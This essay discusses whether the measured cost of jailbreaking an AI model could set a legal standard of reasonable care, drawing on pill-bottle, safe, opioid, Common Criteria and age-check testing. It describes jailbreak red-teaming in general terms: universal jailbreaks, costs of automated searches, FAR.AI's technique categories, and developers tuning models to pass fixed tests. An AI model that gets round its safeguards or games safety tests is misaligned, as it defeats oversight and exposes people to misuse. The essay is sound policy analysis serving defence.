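Two developers leave out the same inexpensive filter. An attacker happens to choose the first developer's model and causes $10 million of harm, while nobody attacks the second. Only the first developer faces a ruinous lawsuit, although both were equally careless. Philosophers call this moral luck, where people are blamed differently because of results they did not control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the term familiar in the 1970s.

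In this case, the easiest attack that would have worked is a good measure of fault. It is the same for both models, so both developers were equally at fault, no matter who attacked them. A standard test can show this before any harm occurs. For example, Timm and colleagues ran the same pool of jailbreaks against every model.

Liability still differs, because negligence law compensates people for injuries and the second developer has injured nobody. The difference is not entirely arbitrary, because both developers had the same incentive to prevent the harm. If each had a 10% chance of causing the $10 million loss, each faced an expected liability of $1 million, which should have persuaded both to buy a filter that cost less than that and would have prevented the loss. This incentive fails if the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. Ramakrishnan argues that liability after the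 event is inadequate by itself and that governments also need to regulate developers in advance. A regulator could require both companies to use the filter before anyone is harmed.

However, luck can affect the measure. Suppose a hobbyist finds and posts a jailbreak for the first model but never looks at the second. The quickest attack on the first model now takes seconds, while the quickest attack on the second still takes a week of searching. Comparing those times would make the first developer look much more careless, only because the hobbyist chose to look at its model.

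Separating the effort needed to discover a method from the effort needed to reuse it removes most of this problem. Discovery took the same effort against both developers, so they were equally careful or careless until the method was posted. The posting was bad luck for the first developer, but its fault from then on depends on how it responds. The second developer may need to respond too, because a careful company would test the posted method if it could plausibly work on its own model.

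## Where is safety already judged by how long it takes to defeat?

Outside AI, competing products are commonly tested against the same attack before any of them has hurt anyone. Regulators and testing bodies have tests or rules of this kind for pill bottles, safes, opioid tablets, security products and online age checks. The people who wrote them had to decide who counts as the attacker, what the attacker may use and how much a pass should count.

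### Pill bottles

American law requires child-resistant packaging for aspirin, most oral prescription drugs and many household chemicals. *Poison Prevention Packaging*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires the package to be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time, and not difficult for normal adults to use. The definition explicitly does not require the package to stop every child.

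Children aged 42 to 51 months test the packages in groups of 50. A tester seats two of them somewhere familiar, such as their nursery school, gives each an identical package and asks them to open it. They have five minutes, and may talk, watch each other and bang or pry at the package. The tester then opens another package in front of them without explaining how, tells them they can use their teeth if they haven't tried that, and gives them five more minutes.

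At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% over the full ten minutes. Because a small group could produce a lucky result, the number of children tested depends on how clear the result is. These are the limits for the first five minutes:

| Children tested so far | Pass | Test 50 more | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Up to 3 open it | 4–10 | 11 or more |
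| 100 | Up to 10 | 11–18 | 19 or more |
| 150 | Up to 18 | 19–25 | 26 or more |
| 200 | Up to 30 | – | 31 or more |

A package that 15% of all children could open would have at most about a 5% chance of passing with the first 50.

The same package must also pass a test with 100 adults aged 50 to 70. At least 90% of them must open it within five minutes, using only the printed instructions, and then open and properly close a second one within a minute. Manufacturers may sell one size of each product in an ordinary package labeled for households without young children.

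To sell the listed products, a manufacturer must use a package that meets these standards, but it can choose the design because the law forbids the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) from prescribing one. A package that passes therefore complies with the rule. Passing would not necessarily defeat an injured family's lawsuit, although a jury would probably give it some weight. The standards are still much clearer than the federal rule on cigarette lighters, which left a jury to decide what "easily" meant.

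The adult test used to be easier to pass. CPSC (1994) explained that the original requirements were written before child-resistant packaging was widely used, when there was little experience to base them on. The following year, CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced a panel of adults aged 18 to 45 with a panel of older adults. A cap that older people cannot manage may also protect children less, because the owner may leave it off.

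### Safes

The private testing company UL rates burglary-resistant safes under UL 687. UL (2009) lists ten classes. The door and front of a TL-15 safe withstand tools for 15 minutes, and the door and body of a TXTL-60X6 safe withstand tools, torches and explosives for an hour.

The minutes are "net working time". According to Dean Safe's *Truth about TL ratings*, a retailer's guide, the clock runs only while the testers are using a tool on the safe, so it stops while they replace a broken drill bit. Their tools include picks, carbide drills and portable electric tools. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* says there are two testers. Another retailer, Safe and Vault Store, adds that they have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, a safe fails the TL-15 or TL-30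 test if the testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face.

A 15-minute rating measures how long the work takes experts who have already studied the safe, so it leaves out nearly all the discovery effort. A burglar without the blueprints would probably need far longer. This measure makes sense for safes because drilling is slow and a burglar has to repeat it for every safe.

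The rating also covers only the sides that UL attacked. A TL-15 safe may be weaker at the back, much as Grok 4.5 resisted FAR.AI's jailbreaks in biology but not in other subjects. Anyone relying on a rating, including a court, would need to know what the testers didn't test.

Passing the test matters more commercially than legally. American Security Safes notes that insurers may require a rated safe for certain levels of cover. A shop owner can then compare the price of a better safe with the cost of insurance, and nobody has to decide whether a safe rated for 15 minutes was "reasonable".

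These ratings have no equivalent of the older adults' test. A safe hardly needs one, because its owners have the combination and a thicker door does not hinder them. A chatbot has no comparable way to distinguish a nurse from someone pretending to be one, unless the developer checks credentials.

### Opioid tablets

Drug companies make some opioid tablets hard to crush or dissolve, so that people cannot easily snort or inject them. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) recommends that laboratory tests establish "the degree of effort required to bypass or defeat" the tablet's protection.

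Laboratory staff try both simple methods, using household items such as spoons and coffee grinders, and sophisticated ones. Once a method defeats the protection, they do not need to try more sophisticated ones, so they are in effect looking for the easiest attack that works. The FDA also suggests asking people who abuse opioids how they would defeat the protection, which helps keep the test close to what real attackers do.

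A later stage measures whether tampering is still worthwhile. Experienced recreational users try the drug and rate how much they like it from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. The tampered-with tablet must score lower than an ordinary version of the drug by more than a set margin:

**required margin = δ × (average score of the ordinary version − 50)**

The company chooses δ, a fraction between 0 and 1, before the study begins. If the ordinary version averages 80 and δ is 0.3, the margin is 9 points, so the protected tablet must average below 71 by enough to rule out chance. The FDA has not set one δ for every company, but choosing it in advance stops a company from picking a flattering margin after seeing the results.

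The protection as a whole also has no fixed pass mark. The FDA expects products to keep improving, so it compares each new one with those already on the market, and a tablet that resists tampering less well than an approved version may not qualify for the label. The FDA's standard for generic copies is that they be "no less abuse deterrent" than the original, according to RAPS's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids*. Such comparisons raise the standard as products improve, without anyone having to revise a number, but the standard is only as demanding as the products already on sale.

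If the tablet passes, the company may describe the protection on the label, provided the label also says that abuse is still possible. The label describes the laboratory tests only in general terms, so that readers don't learn from it how to defeat the tablet. If people learn to defeat the tablet anyway, the FDA may require a new label. The FDA also requires studies after launch to see whether abuse falls, because it has little evidence on how well the earlier tests predict this.

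When the FDA wrote the guidance, these technologies had not been shown to deter the most common form of abuse, swallowing several intact tablets. Making a tablet hard to snort could also lead people to inject it instead, which is more dangerous. Similarly, even if one model takes a lot of effort to jailbreak, people may still get what they want by asking plainly or by moving to a weaker model.

Some patients need tablets without the protection, such as hospice patients who have difficulty swallowing. The FDA therefore wants unprotected opioids to remain available.

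### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

*CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluators' manual for the Common Criteria certification scheme, gives an attack points for time and four other factors: the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to attack it and equipment. The total is the "attack potential" that someone needs to succeed.

In the earlier example, an expert spends three weeks finding a universal jailbreak for a hosted chatbot and posts it for somebody with no training to paste in. If the expert used public information, ordinary accounts and attack software written for the purpose, one reasonable way to score the two attacks is as follows.

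| Factor | Possible points | Finding the jailbreak | Pasting it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to only a few insiders) | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (at least a month of access) | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | 4 | 0 |
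| **Total** | | **18** | **1** |

The manual rates a total of up to 9 points as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High and anything above that as Beyond High. A developer states in advance which class of attacker its product can withstand, and the product fails if a single attack within that class succeeds. If the developer of a chatbot claimed that it could withstand Moderate attackers, the expert's attack, at 18 points, would make it fail. The same attack would not count against a claim of Enhanced-Basic, but the pasted version would make the chatbot fail under either claim.

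The manual's worked example also scores 1. An office system lets users choose a four-digit PIN with no repeated digits or simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possible PINs, and it locks for an hour after six wrong guesses. An attacker who stops after five guesses and waits for the count to reset can make 60 guesses an hour, so finding the right PIN takes about 42 hours on average. The lock slows the attacker considerably, but getting past it requires no skill, and the system fails. A chatbot developer whose only defence was a limit on queries could expect a similar score.

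The points depend a good deal on the evaluator's judgement. If another evaluator rated the expert only "proficient" and the software standard, the total would fall from 18 to 11, and the chatbot would fail even the Enhanced-Basic claim. The manual describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting for different technologies. It also warns that attack tools requiring little expertise may become freely available. A capable AI agent could be such a tool for attacking chatbots, and might remove most of the expertise points.

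Evaluators of smartcards, the chips in bank cards and passports, give one score for finding an attack and another for carrying it out, partly because someone may publish a script for it on the internet. They then add the two scores, according to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020). If an expert spent three weeks finding a jailbreak and then published it, a court using the same method could still include those three weeks in the total for someone who spent a minute pasting it in.

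Adding the scores makes more sense when each attack requires a stolen card and laboratory equipment. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides by specialists in rating attacks, discusses how well the smartcard method suits connected devices. It calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and says remote attacks matter much more than physical ones for these devices. It adds that manufacturers can regularly patch connected devices, which is often difficult with smartcards. Both differences apply to hosted AI models.

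### Age checks

The UK's Online Safety Act requires some websites, including pornography sites, to use age checks that are "highly effective" at telling children from adults. Ofcom enforces the Act, and its *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) lists four criteria: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. For robustness, a service should take appropriate steps against workarounds that are "easily accessible to children" and that children might reasonably be expected to use.

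This specifies an attacker but no time limit or score. A child who borrows a parent's phone is an obvious concern, but a passport forged with professional equipment probably is not. As in negligence law, the question is roughly which attacks the service should expect. Some age checks, such as a box that users tick to say they are over 18, are too easy to defeat to count.

The service, its supplier or an independent laboratory can do the testing. Certification may help a service show that its checks are good enough, but it does not guarantee compliance, and neither does choosing a method that Ofcom considers capable of being highly effective. Robin Tombs, the chief executive of the age-check company Yoti, complained in Biometric Update's *Ofcom publishes highly anticipated age assurance statement* that this leaves too much open to interpretation. Children could easily fool some of the listed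 methods, Tombs said, unless the service also checks that a live person is in front of the camera. (Yoti sells age checks, so stricter rules might well be good for its business.)

The complaint had some basis. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) examined 32 services that completed more than 69 million age checks in total between July and December 2025. Most had taken steps against circumvention, but some had not added the live-person check. Circumvention still appeared to be low, although Ofcom warns that some may have gone unreported.

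Children may not need to get around an age check if they can use a service without one. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no age check, and some of these had become more popular. It is also hard to tell how many adults the checks wrongly turn away, because only six services gave Ofcom figures on successful appeals. The pill-bottle rule accounts better for the effect on adults, since a package fails if too many adults cannot open it.

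### What copying changes

Specifying the attacker would also work well for AI models. "Children aged 42 to 51 months" is a much more useful description than "a determined attacker", and a developer could say that its filters should stop untrained adults from getting help with explosives. The description would have to vary by subject and include the tools such people now have. A test on untrained adults working by hand would be weak evidence of how well the filters stop untrained adults using an AI agent.

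A fixed test would only partly work for AI safeguards. A safe maker who knows which drills UL will use still has to build a door that withstands drills, and that door also keeps out burglars. But a chatbot developer who knows which jailbreaks are in the test can block those exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. The procedure and the pass mark could be public, but the prompts would have to be secret and change regularly. The rule of testing more children when the result is close could be adopted almost unchanged, and it would help because chance has a large effect on the results when only a few experts are timed.

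The usability limit may be even more important for models than for bottles. A chatbot that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. Testing the same version on attackers and on ordinary users, as the pill-bottle rule requires, would prevent a developer from passing with such a chatbot. The rule's exceptions could carry over too. Giving professionals a less restricted model is a bit like selling a plain bottle to a household without children, though the developer would have to verify who they are.

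A jailbreak test modeled on the one for child-resistant bottles would not predict how many other people could succeed, because a jailbreak can be shared. If 15% of the children in a test can open a bottle, roughly 15% of similar children at home could probably open it too. If 100 untrained adults each spend an hour trying to jailbreak a chatbot and 15 succeed, the chatbot would meet the same 85% standard. But if one of the 15 posts the working prompt, the other 85 and anyone else who finds the post can jailbreak the chatbot in a minute.

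Halfway through the pill-bottle test, the tester shows the children how to open the package, so the test allows for some copying. The share of children who must fail to open it then drops only from 85% to 80%. A good cap still works after the demonstration because opening it takes strength and coordination that most small children don't have. A jailbreak usually depends on knowing what to type, so most adults who had seen it done could repeat it. Few safeguards would pass a test that included such a demonstration unless the developer had already fixed the weakness.

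The same problem undermines working time as a measure. Drilling into ten TL-15 safes takes a burglar at least 150 minutes, but a universal jailbreak that took seven hours to find can be used on a thousand requests with almost no further work.

Periodic revision is therefore necessary for models too, but it must be much faster. The CPSC proposed changing its packaging tests in October 1990 and adopted the final rule in July 1995. That delay was tolerable partly because each year's small children are no better at opening bottles than the previous year's. In computer security, the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) tells evaluators to repeat their search of public databases for new weaknesses if 30 days have passed since the last one. Even 30 days would be too long for a hosted chatbot if a working jailbreak appeared on a public forum the day after the test.

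## Could a minimum cost of bypass be the standard of reasonable robustness?

A manufacturer of safes can find out before the sale whether its product withstands the required tools for the required time. A minimum cost of bypass would give AI developers similar notice. It would probably be fairly good at identifying developers that took too little care, but meeting it would be poor proof that a developer took enough, because nobody can test every attack and the cost of a bypass can fall to almost nothing overnight.

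The standard could be a fixed amount of money or expert time, an amount that rises with the possible harm, a list of known attacks that must fail, or a written argument that links measured effort to expected misuse. These can give different answers about the same incident. Suppose a company tests a hosted model in March. An automated search needs an average of $800 in queries to find a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, and experts need nine hours. The company fixes the jailbreaks they find, and none of the attacks on a published list works. On 1 July someone posts a new universal jailbreak on a forum, and the company learns of it on 3 July. On 14 July a man who cannot program pastes it into the model, and two days later he has ransomware that locks a hospital group's computers and causes $30 million in losses. The company fixes the jailbreak on 20 July.

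### A fixed floor

A legislature or regulator could decide that safeguards are reasonable if finding a universal jailbreak costs at least $500, or takes an expert at least five hours. A tester would search for jailbreaks and compare the average cost or time with that minimum. An outside organisation such as FAR.AI can test the dollar standard through the ordinary API, without the developer's help. Testing the time standard requires skilled people, so a public body such as AISI would be better suited to it.

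The model in the hospital case meets both floors in March but fails both on 14 July, because pasting in the jailbreak then costs only a few cents. The rule therefore has to specify the date on which the cost of bypass is measured, and whether that means the cost of discovering a jailbreak or of reusing one. If the rule measured the cost of reuse on the day of the attack, every developer would fail as soon as anyone posted a working jailbreak for its model, however quickly the developer reacted.

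A standard that sets a minimum dollar cost also has to define the search for a jailbreak that the cost covers. Timm and colleagues calculated the cost of jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in several ways, and whether these models meet a $500 floor depends on the calculation used.

| How the attacker searches | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 | Result with a $500 floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As FAR.AI did, averaging over all the jailbreaks found | $278 | $58 | Both fail |
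| For one jailbreak, trying each candidate on 8 requests first | $393 | $164 | Both fail |
| The same, but on 20 requests first | $667 | $244 | Gemini passes, Grok fails |
| The same, but with no quick first test | $3,300 | $925 | Both pass |

(The last three rows give the median of the five subject areas.) Even a tiny change to the attack can affect whether a model passes. If the attacker in the second row required candidates to work on only three of the eight requests, instead of four, the cost of bypassing Gemini would rise from $393 to $506 and the model would pass. Google could also make it pass by raising its API prices by 28%.

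It is best to assume that attackers search as cheaply as known methods allow. Timm and colleagues tried first tests of different sizes, and three requests was the cheapest, at $285 for Gemini and $122 for Grok, so both models would fall below the floor. This assumption fits the idea of judging a developer by the cheapest attack that would have worked. But a model could then drop below the floor because somebody had written a more efficient search program, and a company would have to track such programs to know whether it still complied.

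### A floor that rises with the harm

A regulator might accept a $500 bypass for phishing emails and demand $10,000 for ransomware. To choose those amounts, it would need to estimate how much harm each level of protection lets through. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, start from a simple product for each route to harm:

**expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success**

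They add up the harm from each route and subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They then adjust for how the developer releases the model, counting public API access as 1, access for vetted users as less than 1, and published weights as possibly more than 1. They use the result to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but a regulator could use the same calculation to set a minimum cost of bypass.

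Suppose that when a bypass costs $800, 20 attackers a year get through, and each has a 10% chance of causing $30 million of damage. The expected harm is $60 million a year. If raising the cost to $10,000 reduced the number of successful attackers to two, the expected harm would fall to $6 million. A regulator willing to tolerate $10 million of expected harm a year would reject a model that can be bypassed for $800 and accept one that takes $10,000. The model in the hospital case would then fail on its March figures, months before anyone posted the jailbreak.

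A minimum cost of bypass would be difficult to set because the evidence is weak. Cyber is the better documented of the two kinds of misuse that Anterola and colleagues examine, yet the estimate they use for annual global cybercrime losses is $500 billion, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe most of their other inputs as illustrative. They conclude that the evidence for biology is too thin to support any number, although a high minimum would matter most there.

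A legislature could instead borrow an existing threshold. California and New York already regulate risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. But a $30 million loss is far below $1 billion, so a floor that applied only to such catastrophes would not help the hospital group unless the outage also hurt many patients.

### A list of attacks that must fail

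FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards (Timm et al., July 2026) says a developer should have "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that no known or readily discoverable version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces a usable answer. It covers the same subjects as the AI Security Leaderboard but does not set a minimum cost of bypass.

The list has 67 techniques. Of these, 23 are ways of presenting a harmful request, 21 are additions such as an invented persona, 17 disguise the text or convert it to another medium, and six are follow-up messages. A tester picks one way of presenting the request, adds whatever else they want, and uses at most one disguise. That allows more than 100 million combinations, so FAR.AI tests a sample of 1,500. FAR.AI runs the test itself, but governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers can ask for the unredacted version, so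 they could check the results.

Even if all 1,000 random combinations in the sample fail, about 300,000 of the 100 million could still work. Timm and colleagues accept that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. But they say that failing it guarantees that a model lacks state-of-the-art security, because other developers already use defences against these attacks. That is close to what a plaintiff has to prove in a negligence case, so a failed test would be useful evidence even if the standard were not law.

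In the hospital case, the company meets the standard in March. Whether it still does in July depends on what was in the forum post. If the jailbreak combined listed techniques in a new way, it was arguably "readily discoverable" and the company falls short. If the jailbreak used a new technique, the company still complies until FAR.AI revises the list, even though the jailbreak has been public for two weeks.

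### A safety case based on effort

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying established safety engineering to AI, engineers normally identify the hazards, assess and control the risks, and set an acceptable level of risk, then justify what they did in the safety argument. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* how a developer could make such a case using measured attacker effort.

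Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a misuser would need. A paid red team then tries to get the model to answer them. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent. Whenever the developer would have banned a member's account, it leaves the account open and adds the time that a separate team needed to get around a ban.

The next step converts time into harm. For a given route to disaster, the yearly risk is:

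**attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success**

The average chance depends on how long people are willing to keep trying, and safeguards lower it by making each stage take longer. If a misuser needs *r* answers to reach a stage and could get *Q* of them a day from an unprotected model, reaching it takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them, where *E*(*r*) is the time needed to evade the safeguards, estimated from the red team's results.

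Suppose 50 people a year attempt something that would cause $100 million of damage. Each needs 100 answers from the model, which takes 20 days at five a day, and anyone who gets that far has a 10% chance of success. If 30 of the 50 would persist for 20 days, an unprotected model allows $300 million of expected harm a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only two people would persist for 80, expected harm falls to $20 million. If $5 million of that would have happened without any AI model, the protected model adds $15 million. The developer compares that $15 million with a limit it set in advance.

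The model's result depends heavily on the number of people who persist. If it were six rather than two, the model would add $55 million, even with the same red-team measurements. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that testers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the best reason for trying anyway, which is that a developer that never measures risk cannot justify saying that its safeguards are sufficient.

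The example covers only novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on the attempt. It requires continued testing after release, with a red team that can search forums and buy jailbreaks as misusers do. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was fast enough.

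A promise to act within a month would not have protected the hospital. The company would have kept that promise, since it fixed the jailbreak 17 days after learning of it, but the attacker needed only two days. Clymer and colleagues say that the month is arbitrary and leave fast attacks as an open problem. A court could still use the safety case, because it would contain the mistaken assumption, and the company would have to explain why it had thought a month was safe for ransomware.

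The developer writes the case, hires the red team and chooses the limit, so an auditor or regulator would have to check all three. A developer could also stay below the limit without taking reasonable care. If a $1 million filter would cut the added risk from $15 million to $5 million, leaving it out is negligent under the Hand formula even if the limit is $25 million.

### Objections and replies

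All four forms rely on searches that may find nothing, and a failed search gives only a lower bound on the cost, but that is enough to check a floor. If jailbreaks turn up at random at a steady rate, a tester who spends three times the floor without finding one can be 95% confident that the average cost is above it. Checking a $500 floor this way costs $1,500 for each subject, while checking a $50,000 floor costs $150,000. More seriously, the bound applies only to the kind of attack that the tester tried. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite research in which attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 defences whose designers had reported almost no failures. A serious test would have to include such attacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, since real attackers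 may put in much more effort than the red team.

Developers may also train their models to pass the test. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small Alibaba model with a version that had undergone extra safety training. In that version, the success rate of attacks that used a second model to rewrite prompts fell from 98% to 75%, but the success rate of optimised suffixes rose from 36% to 67%. A test that used only rewriting would have shown an improvement. FAR.AI has withheld some attacks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, and the huge number of combinations makes memorising them impractical. Training against the whole class of attacks is what the standard is meant to encourage. Clymer and colleagues forbid the developer to train on the red team's queries, except through the routine fixes that it also applies to real users.

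Test results go out of date quickly, which is a good reason not to issue certificates that last for years. FAR.AI plans to retest with each major release and revise its list as attacks change, while the red team in the safety case tests continuously. Continuous testing is expensive, though, and a small developer might reasonably ask for a longer interval if its model can do little harm.

Attackers can respond to a strong safeguard by switching to the weakest model available. This weakens the case for holding one developer to a high standard, as developers know. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an OpenAI policy that lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI may do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and it stays more protective than the rival. Anterola and colleagues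 argue that a common minimum would reduce this pressure, because no company could gain by going below it. The minimum would work only where the law applied, and a determined attacker could still download an open-weight model from elsewhere.

Any of these standards could also lead developers to make models that refuse too much, unless a model also fails the test when it refuses too many harmless requests. Under the pill-bottle rule, packaging similarly fails if too many older adults can't open it. If a developer can't meet both requirements for a subject, it could offer the risky answers only to vetted professionals.

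Ramakrishnan is most worried by the objection that liability may discourage developers from looking for flaws. Test records that prove a company knew of a danger can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. The form of release also matters, because API logs tie an attacker to a model, while victims of an attack that used an open-weight model may never be able to prove which model it was.

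A public standard helps with part of this problem, because outsiders can run the test whether or not the developer wants to know the result. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that harm someone and had not hired credible, independent investigators. Independent investigators may be hard to find. He notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the testing organisations, may still own shares in those companies, and need their cooperation to get access to models. Clymer and colleagues would bar red-team members from holding equity in the developer. It is unclear whether a careless tester would have to pay damages. In 1995 the House of Lords held that a classification society that had passed a damaged ship as seaworthy owed no duty to the owners of the cargo that sank with it.

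### Industry practice as evidence

Until a legislature adopts a standard, a court would most likely hear about one as evidence of what careful developers do. The leading American case on such evidence is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, which would have picked up the weather warnings. According to Casebriefs' *The T. J. Hooper*, the cargo owners sued the barge owner, who brought in the tug owner, and the trial court held both liable because the vessels were unseaworthy.

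The tug owner's best argument on appeal was that most tugs did not carry radios. Learned Hand, who wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion 15 years later, rejected it. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices (quoted in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*). Courts have the final say, he wrote, and some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

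Hand did not need to go that far, because some tug operators already had radios, and he thought they were right and the others too slack. AI developers were in a similar position in July 2026, when two of the four that FAR.AI tested had defences that stopped its attacks. A developer without such defences could not excuse itself by pointing to others that lacked them too. It could argue that a radio was cheap and ready to use, while layered safeguards took the leading companies more than a year to build, but that argument gets weaker as the methods for building them become public.

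*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the tugboat case to argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry legal force because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and not merely by common practice. Such a document can probably count as evidence, but the case shows only that a court may demand more than an industry does, not that it will accept a private organisation's view of what is reasonable.

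A jury could apply FAR.AI's standard more easily than a general framework, because it leads to a test that a model passes or fails. But the standard has less authority, since it is the work of one non-profit and the industry has not agreed to it. The developer would certainly point this out, and the plaintiff could answer that the defences behind the standard come from the developer's own competitors.

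### Legal effect and the burden of proof

A legislature that adopted a standard would also have to decide what happens when a model meets it or falls short.

| Legal effect | If the model falls short | If the model meets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive | The developer was careless | The developer was careful |
| Presumption | The developer must prove that it took care | The plaintiff must prove carelessness, as now |
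| Safe harbour | The ordinary rules apply | The law shields the developer from some or all liability |
| One piece of evidence | The jury weighs it | The jury weighs it |

American law already treats some breaches of safety statutes as conclusive. In 1920, New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself. A measured cost of bypass should not decide a case by itself, because it is less clear-cut than whether a buggy's lights were on. Gemini's result under a $500 floor, for example, can depend on whether an attacker keeps a candidate after three successes or four.

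A presumption is more forgiving, because the developer can still explain the failure. Ramakrishnan describes a weaker version, in which the jury may infer carelessness without further proof, and a stronger one, in which the jury must find for the plaintiff unless the developer proves that it was probably not negligent. Ramakrishnan's proposal covers models that plainly malfunction and does not extend to jailbreaks in general, but much of the reasoning applies to a model that fails against well-known attacks. Such a failure strongly suggests that the developer left out a specific precaution, and the developer has the records and most of the expertise needed to show otherwise.

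A safe harbour would give developers the most certainty. Kierans and colleagues point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's accident liability, and suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI companies to adopt strict safety practices voluntarily. Ramakrishnan notes that a company's lawyers can argue more effectively for best practices when following them offers some legal protection. But developers might stop at the minimum. FAR.AI's standard is particularly unsuitable as a safe harbour because it leaves out attacks that adapt to the target. In the hospital case, a safe harbour based on the March test would protect a company that left a public jailbreak working for 17 days.

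Ramakrishnan also suggests a possible, much harsher rule for catastrophes. If a developer left out a precaution that at least one comparable developer used, and that precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe, the company would pay penalties or extra damages and its directors would be personally liable. This would write Hand's remark about the slack tug owners into statute. The rule could also make companies reluctant to be the first to adopt a new safeguard, if they expected to be punished for dropping it later.

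Congress may settle some of these questions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Under a duty of care, someone would still have to decide how hard a safeguard must be to bypass.

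If a model fails the test against attacks that competitors already stop, courts should presume that the developer was careless. The developer could rebut this by proving that better safeguards would have turned away too many honest users, or avoid liability by showing that those safeguards would not have stopped this attacker. Passing the test should count only as evidence in the developer's favour. The plaintiff would have to test the version that the attacker used, so a developer that had not kept a copy should also face the presumption.

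Under that rule, the company in the hospital case would start with an advantage because it passed the list test in March. The hospital group would have to prove carelessness in the ordinary way. Its best evidence would be that the company knew about the jailbreak for 11 days before the attack, which a crude temporary filter might have stopped.
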